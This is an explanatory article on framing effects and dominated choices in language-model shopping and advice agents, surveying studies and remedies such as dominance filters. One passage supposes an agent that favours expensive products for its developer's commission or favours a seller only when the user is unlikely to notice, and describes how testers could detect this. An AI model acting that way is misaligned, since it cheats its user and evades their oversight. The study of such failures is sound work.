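A household buys $6,000 of goods a year through an agent, counted at the lowest available prices. For 40% of that spending, a seller offers the same product for 5% more with more appealing wording, and the agent picks the dearer listing half the time. The household loses

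$6,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.05 = $60 a year.

| Buyer | Yearly spending | Loss in the example | Loss if the agent pays the premium on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $6,000 | $60 | $300 |
| Company | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

A million such households would lose $60 million between them, though few would notice $60 missing from a year's shopping.

The loss also depends on the premium the seller chooses. Suppose the dearer listing's share of purchases falls in a straight line, from 100% with no premium to 50% at a 5% premium and zero at 10%. With a premium of *g*, the buyer loses an average of

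*g*(1 − 10*g*)

of the lower price on each purchase. This is 1.6% when the premium is 2%, 2.5% when it is 5%, and 1.6% again when it is 8%, because by then the agent usually refuses to pay. In this simple case, the buyer loses most at exactly the premium where the agent chooses each listing half the time.

### Can the wording carry information?

All this assumes that the two listings are equally good. But the agent might infer something from the choice of words that the stated facts leave out. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that two descriptions are equivalent for a decision only if the reader can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

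Speakers often choose their words for a reason. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people poured water from a full cup into an empty one. When the experimenters then asked for "a half-empty cup", people were more likely to offer the one that had started full. In another experiment, people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how well typical players shoot, and guessed lower after reading the "made" version. A third group read both figures for the player, together with a guess from someone in the second group. Its ratings shifted in the same direction even though it saw the player's record unframed, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

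By this reasoning, an agent that pays more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" may have inferred that the seller has grounds for confidence. But the reliability of that inference depends on the seller's motives. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker and listener had competing interests. Leong (2018) reports that competing speakers no longer chose their words based on a reference point, and that listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different wordings. A seller who wants a higher price has interests that compete with the buyer's, so an agent that treats the seller's wording as friendly advice is more trusting than people were in those experiments.

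The descriptions of G+ and G− leave hardly anything to infer, because they already list every prize and its chance. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that even for choices between a sure thing and a gamble, nobody has shown that speakers' reasons for choosing gain or loss wording would justify listeners' choices.

### The "at least" reading

Readers may also interpret a number differently from how the experimenter intended. In Tversky and Kahneman's public health problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One wording says that a programme is certain to save 200 of them, and the other says that 400 will die under the same programme. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes a similar problem in which 64% of participants took the number to mean "at least" and only 30% "exactly". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads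 the numbers this way can sensibly prefer the certain programme under the first wording but not the second. The framing effect appeared only among people with the "at least" reading, and it disappeared when the options stated both how many people would live and how many would die.

In *Exactly* (2013), Simmons and Nelson, writing as Joe and Leif, repeated an experiment in which Mandel had simply added the word "exactly". Mandel had about 38 people per group, and 59% chose the certain programme in the gain wording and 43% in the loss wording. With about 98 people per group, Simmons and Nelson found a strong framing effect despite the added word. A colleague who uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom version had recently got 63% and 25%, respectively, from 250 students.

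The "at least" reading is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the replication does not refute Mandel's other result, because stating both halves of the outcome changes the description more than adding a word does. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also reports that completing the description of the certain option radically changes the effect.

Neither result justifies choosing G−. The chances in each gamble add up to 100%, so none of them can be higher than stated unless another is lower. McKenzie and colleagues also think the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles over money.

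### Price, objectives and chance

A buyer may take a higher price as a sign of better quality, and Buecheler and colleagues say their audit can't rule out that models do the same. That inference makes no sense when the agent knows the two products are identical, and GPT-4o almost never paid 10% more in that case. When the products might differ, the description effect is more informative than the violation rate, because a belief that more expensive products are better should raise violations under both descriptions. Subtracting one violation rate from the other therefore removes most of that belief's influence.

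An agent could also have a different objective from the one its user gave it. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, treat this as a separate problem from failing to achieve the right objective. They measure the failure as

expected utility of the best answers − expected utility of the model's answers,

with the same utility function in both terms. In mathematics, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the difference is simply the model's error rate. Qian and He found a shortfall across models and tasks, and training models towards human preferences reduced it without removing it. However, their measure doesn't distinguish a careless model from one that lacks the ability to find the answer.

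Comparing the transparent and masked forms helps to tell the two problems apart. An agent that favours expensive products, perhaps because its developer earns a commission, should choose them in the transparent form too. An agent that is trying to save money but misses the comparison should make mistakes mainly in the masked form. A third possibility is that an agent favours one seller only when the user is unlikely to notice. To detect this, the tester can make each seller's listing the dominated one equally often and check whether the mistakes all benefit the same seller.

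Some agents may have no stable objective and respond to whichever words stand out. Their choices are mistakes only by the user's standard, though the household still loses the $60.

Random error is the remaining explanation, and repeating the questions can help distinguish it from preference. When the violation rate is below 50%, a large description effect may mean only that the agent answers more erratically when the comparison is difficult. This is a different fault from a steady preference for the worse option, but it also costs money, because an agent that guesses between two listings identical except for price will pay the higher price half the time.

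### Do dominated choices predict other failures?

There is some evidence that people who do better on such tests also do better in life. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested how closely people's choices fit with maximising some utility function. A one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This is a correlation, and people can choose consistently but still pick dominated options.

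Psychologists have a broader test, Adult Decision-Making Competence. It has 87 items in seven groups, one of which measures resistance to framing (UBC Sauder, *Adult – Decision Making Competence*). Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, cite an earlier finding that people who scored better also tended to have better outcomes in real life. They add that researchers rarely check laboratory performance against specific real-life outcomes. A good total score also doesn't show that resistance to framing accounted for the better outcomes.

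Other evidence points the opposite way. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, asked economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those whose probability estimates contradicted one another tended to be more accurate than average, and the researchers found no evidence that inconsistency had harmed them. The closest human evidence on dominance itself is that the university employees in dominated health plans were also more likely to miss out on retirement contributions.

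To validate a dominance test for AI agents, researchers would need to also test the same agents on some other ability, then observe a later outcome. For example, they could measure the description effect for 30 agents on new gambles, score the same agents on a general reasoning test, then give each agent a shopping budget and record how much it overpaid over the next few months. The description effect would have to predict overpayment better than the reasoning score alone, since stronger models will probably do well on everything. With 30 agents, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and with ten agents it must reach 0.63. Several versions of one model would count for less than the same number of unrelated models.

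Nobody appears to have published such a study. The nearest attempt, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), examined human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and concluded that researchers shouldn't interpret a model's scores without evidence that they match its behaviour in realistic tasks. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts tests of human biases and treats lower susceptibility as greater rationality, which assumes the link a validation study would have to establish.

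Success on one test may not carry over to another. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested almost always rejected dominated investments, but they often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or position.

### Why passing proves little

How much we learn from a pass depends on how often a vulnerable agent would also pass. Suppose half of all agents are vulnerable to masked descriptions and half are sound. The pass rates in the next table are invented, but those for the transparent and new masked items roughly follow the human results for G+ and G−.

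| Item | Sound agents that pass | Vulnerable agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Masked and new | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Masked and famous | 99.5% | 93% | 52% |

Passing the transparent item barely changes the initial 50% estimate, because nearly every agent passes it. Passing the famous item changes the estimate only slightly more, because the table assumes that 90% of agents remember the right answer and that the rest do as well as they would on a new item. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that experimental materials can leak into training data.

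### When failing does little harm

Choosing a dominated option can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. Most people choose G− in the masked form, yet most manage their jobs and household budgets well enough. Such pairs are rare, and the worse gamble costs them little. In ordinary life people can also ask a friend, return a bad purchase or avoid the shop next time.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig use observations of this kind to question whether inconsistency usually does much harm. They favour ecological rationality, which judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it. Their literature search found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, of which only four tested whether people lost money as a result. People in those experiments mostly learned quickly. In one, the experimenters repeatedly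 traded against anyone whose choices conflicted with their prices. The reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after the ninth. Arkes and colleagues add that the lack of evidence for harm does not show that inconsistency is harmless.

McKenzie and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the paired decisions. They accept that choosing the dominated combination is an error, but question whether such carefully balanced pairs occur outside the laboratory.

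This argument is a good defence of people who contradict themselves harmlessly, but it is weaker for dominated purchases, because Arkes and colleagues want to judge decisions by their results, and paying $46 for the $40 kettle is a worse result. The argument also relies on feedback. The people in the trading experiment saw their losses round after round, whereas an agent that starts each purchase in a fresh session has no earlier losses to learn from. Its user may never learn about the cheaper listing. The employees who kept their dominated health plans had a similar problem.

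The rarity of misleading pairs does not protect an agent when sellers decide what it reads. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues on five pairs of headphones by how much more GPT-4o would pay for each cue, then retested the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o would pay a premium 13.3 percentage points higher for that cue than for the average of the nine. A seller with access to the same model could test thousands of wordings and show the most effective one to every customer's agent that runs on it. That wording might fail on other models, where the cues that worked best on GPT-4o often had much less effect.

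## What makes dominated choices rarer?

People rarely put options into a standard form before they choose. A program can convert every description to such a form, which Tversky and Kahneman called a canonical representation, and then remove any option that another one dominates.

### A filter for gambles

For two gambles, the program needs four steps:

1. Merge the branches of each gamble that pay the same amount.
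2. List every amount that either gamble can pay, from lowest to highest.
3. For each amount, add up each gamble's chance of paying that much or more.
4. If one gamble's chance is never lower and is higher at least once, discard the other gamble.

*A Random Rule Model* (2026) gives step 3 in symbols. If the amounts are *z*₁ < *z*₂ < … < *z*_M and a gamble pays *z*ₖ with probability *π*ₖ, its chance of paying at least *z*ᵢ is

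*S*ᵢ = *π*ᵢ + *π*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *π*_M.

The next table applies the test to the four-colour marble boxes, where 58% of people chose the worse box.

| Amount | Worse box: chance of at least this | Better box: chance of at least this |
|---|---|---|
| −$15 | 100% | 100% |
| −$10 | 97% | 98% |
| $0 | 97% | 97% |
| $30 | 7% | 7% |
| $45 | 6% | 7% |

The better box is ahead on two rows and behind on none, so the program discards the worse one. With more options it compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for a page of eight listings. The order of the comparisons doesn't matter. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C too, so the program will still discard C even if it has already discarded B.

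The program has to compare the options itself, because showing people the standard form may not help them. Merging branches hid the dominance from many people, and Birnbaum's display of the chance of winning each prize or more, which resembles step 3, raised the violation rate. Showing people a standard form helps only when it makes the comparison obvious, as it did for the total costs of health plans and the combined results of paired decisions.

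Deleting dominated options also prevents them from acting as decoys, which shift choices between the remaining options. Buchanan and Foster measured how much a dominated third investment shifted a model's odds between the other two. On their index, where lower scores mean bigger shifts, Gemma 4 scored 0.122 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920.

The filter leaves some choices open, such as the one between a certain €10 and a 50% chance of €30. Someone who fears regret might also want to keep an option that the filter removes.

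### Several decisions at once

For simultaneous decisions, the program first lists every combination of one option from each decision and calculates each combination's possible total payoffs and their probabilities. It then applies the filter to the combinations. Tversky and Kahneman's paired decisions have four combinations, and the filter removes only the one that 73% of students chose.

Ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Splitting the decisions into smaller groups leaves fewer combinations to compare, but Ke and Zhang proved that any such grouping can still lead to dominated choices when the risks are correlated.

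Tversky and Kahneman also mention the simpler safeguard of ranking options by their average payoff. A dominated gamble always has a lower average than the gamble that dominates it. The average of a total is also the sum of the averages, so an agent can decide each case separately and still never choose a dominated combination, even if the risks are correlated. But an agent that follows this rule can't be cautious about risk. If a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, the average loss is $300, so the agent would refuse to insure the house for $400. The rule suits a company that makes many small purchases better than a family with one house.

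### Getting the figures out of the text

All these methods need a table of amounts and chances, but an agent is usually given prose, so a person or program has to fill in the table first. The filter can't correct mistakes made at that stage. A program that misread the lung-cancer leaflet as some readers did would record 108 deaths among 100 patients. Checking that the chances add up to 100% would catch that error, but not two prizes that had been swapped.

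Some descriptions don't contain the figures a filter needs to identify dominated options. A best-seller claim has no agreed dollar value, and a list of past results gives only an estimate of the odds. If one gamble has a 60% chance of paying $10, another has a 50% chance, and each is described by 20 past results, the worse gamble will show more wins about one time in five. A filter that treated those results as the true odds would then discard the better gamble.

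Putting the text into a tidier format is not enough either. When Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the two product cards as a structured object instead of ordinary text, the price-equivalent of a strong best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. The structured object still included the seller's claim. A program would have to remove the claim to neutralise it, which might also remove useful evidence about quality.

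### Stating both chances

The best test of a standard form with language models used advice about risky decisions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* introduced FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a set of 240 invented scenarios, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Each scenario has a gain, a loss and a neutral wording, each with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), which makes 2,880 prompts.

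Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The researchers had valid answers to all three wordings in 6,644 groups. The advice differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of them (32.4%), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42. In 1,301 groups the answer changed from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, and in 681 it changed from "yes" to "uncertain". GPT-4o mini changed its advice most often, in 63% of groups. The other six models ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5.

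The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. One remedy replaced the probability sentence with a standard one that gave both a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The other kept the original sentence but added an instruction to identify both probabilities and base the advice on them, whatever the phrasing.

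| | Advice differs between wordings | Yes becomes no, or the reverse | Rise in risk score with loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Both chances stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |
| Instruction to look past the phrasing | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |

Stating both chances removed almost all the effect of wording. The remaining 6.7% disagreement is about what random variation would produce, since answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the researchers repeated a conversational prompt.

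This success is partly a result of the method, because the models received identical prompts whether the user began with the gain or the loss wording. The experiment did not test whether a program could convert real users' messages correctly, since the researchers' templates already contained the right figures. The standard sentence also always put the positive outcome first, and the reverse order might have produced different advice.

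Advice can also be consistent but bad. None of the scenarios contains a dominated option, and the researchers point out that most have no correct answer, since they leave out how much the user stands to gain and how much risk she can bear.

In *DeFrame* (2026), Lim, Kim and Whang propose a method for reducing social bias that takes more computation because it needs several steps for each question. The model answers, rewrites the prompt in the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair response and then revises its answer. This method would be hard to apply to G+ and G−, because a gamble with merged branches has no opposite wording. The model would have to split the branches instead.

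### Letting the model read more

An agent might rely less on the wording if it knew more about the options. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tested this with 11,519 choices. Each scenario put 600 people, 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares of forest or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the risky one saved either all or none. The wording described either what would be saved or what would be lost. Before choosing, a model could read none of seven cards, or up to two, three or four of them, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case.

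The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

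Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but it grew again with more cards for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3. The reductions may not mean that the models became less sensitive to wording, because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording, so any extra reason to choose it would increase safe choices mainly under the loss wording and narrow the gap. The prompt also had a different format when there were no cards.

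The cards might have helped for the same reason as the standard sentence. One card described what each option would save and another what it would lose, so a model that opened both received both wordings. A test could separate the effect of seeing both wordings from the effect of extra facts by using cards that favoured neither option, some with both wordings and some with only one.

Much of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, a disease outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards available, the two models chose the safe option there 73% and 66% of the time, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have been repeating a familiar answer, since the outbreak closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's public health problem, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths.

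### Asking for rational decisions

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to losses and delays, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The researchers then asked the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs.

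The researchers also tried more detailed help on three questions taken from research on prospect theory. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. When they instead added a summary of the theory's findings about human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, rational answers fell by about 29 points. The researchers blame information overload. Another possible explanation is that models copy the mistakes described to them, since Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o's choices moved towards human behaviour it had just read about.

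The more advanced models in this study gave rational answers about preferences 23 points less often than older models of similar scale, although they gave rational answers about beliefs 41 points more often. Their preferences also looked more human. Claude 2 mostly gave the human answer to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible.

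*Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that reasoning models mostly chose the option with the better average payoff, whatever the order of the options. Bini and colleagues' results may differ because none of their twelve models was a reasoning model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also found that larger models tended to behave more like people, and more like an agent that maximises average payoff, than smaller models did. Larger size may therefore make models' preferences more human, while reasoning training may make them less so.

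The studies also define rationality differently. In one of Bini and colleagues' questions, the rational answer is to choose a certain gain of $500 over an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing, and a certain loss of $500 over an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Someone who considers only average payoffs would be indifferent both times, but they would not count her as rational if she gambled both times.

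Reasoning does less to protect a model from the effects of wording when there is nothing to calculate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models that hardly responded to wording in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, yet it changed its advice in 33% of the FRAMEBENCH-HPS prompt groups. Those prompts gave the chance of a "positive outcome" but not its value, so the model could not calculate an average.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that paying people to choose well helps by focusing attention and prolonging thought, so it is more likely to prevent careless errors than errors of perception.

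### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance filter | Dominated options with known payoffs and odds | Very little computing | Errors in extracting the figures |
| Combining decisions before filtering | Dominated combinations | Work that grows rapidly with each decision | Decisions the agent doesn't know about |
| Choosing the highest average | Dominated options and combinations | The user's caution about large risks | Errors in the figures |
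| Stating both chances | Differences between success and failure wording | A rewriting step | Merged branches, and advice that is consistently bad |
| Instruction to look past the phrasing | About a third of the changes in advice | A few lines of prompt | The other two-thirds |
| More information | Part of the wording gap in most models | More reading | Gaps of 28 to 66 points in two models |
| "Rational investor" prompt | About 4 in 100 answers | One sentence | Most of the bias |
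| More reasoning | Many errors of calculation | Time and money | Misread questions |

Changing what choosers see has mostly reduced dominated choices more than asking them to look past the description. Showing people the totals in the paired decisions helped much more than teaching them to split branches. Telling a model about a bias has helped little or made matters worse, but telling it what the user wants can work much better, as it did when shopping agents were told that the user was price sensitive.

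To choose between identical products, an agent only needs to add up each listing's price, delivery and fees and take the lowest total, without reading the seller's description. It needs a language model to establish that the products are identical, and mistakes are most likely at this step. If the agent overlooks a longer guarantee on the $46 kettle, it will discard a listing the user might have preferred.

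Tests of a remedy should measure the violation rate in both the masked and transparent forms of a question, as well as the difference between them. Suppose an agent chooses the dominated option in 45% of masked questions and 5% of transparent ones, and a new prompt changes these rates to 35% and 30%. The description effect has fallen from 40 points to 5, but if there are equal numbers of each kind of question, the agent now chooses the dominated option 32.5% of the time overall, up from 25%.
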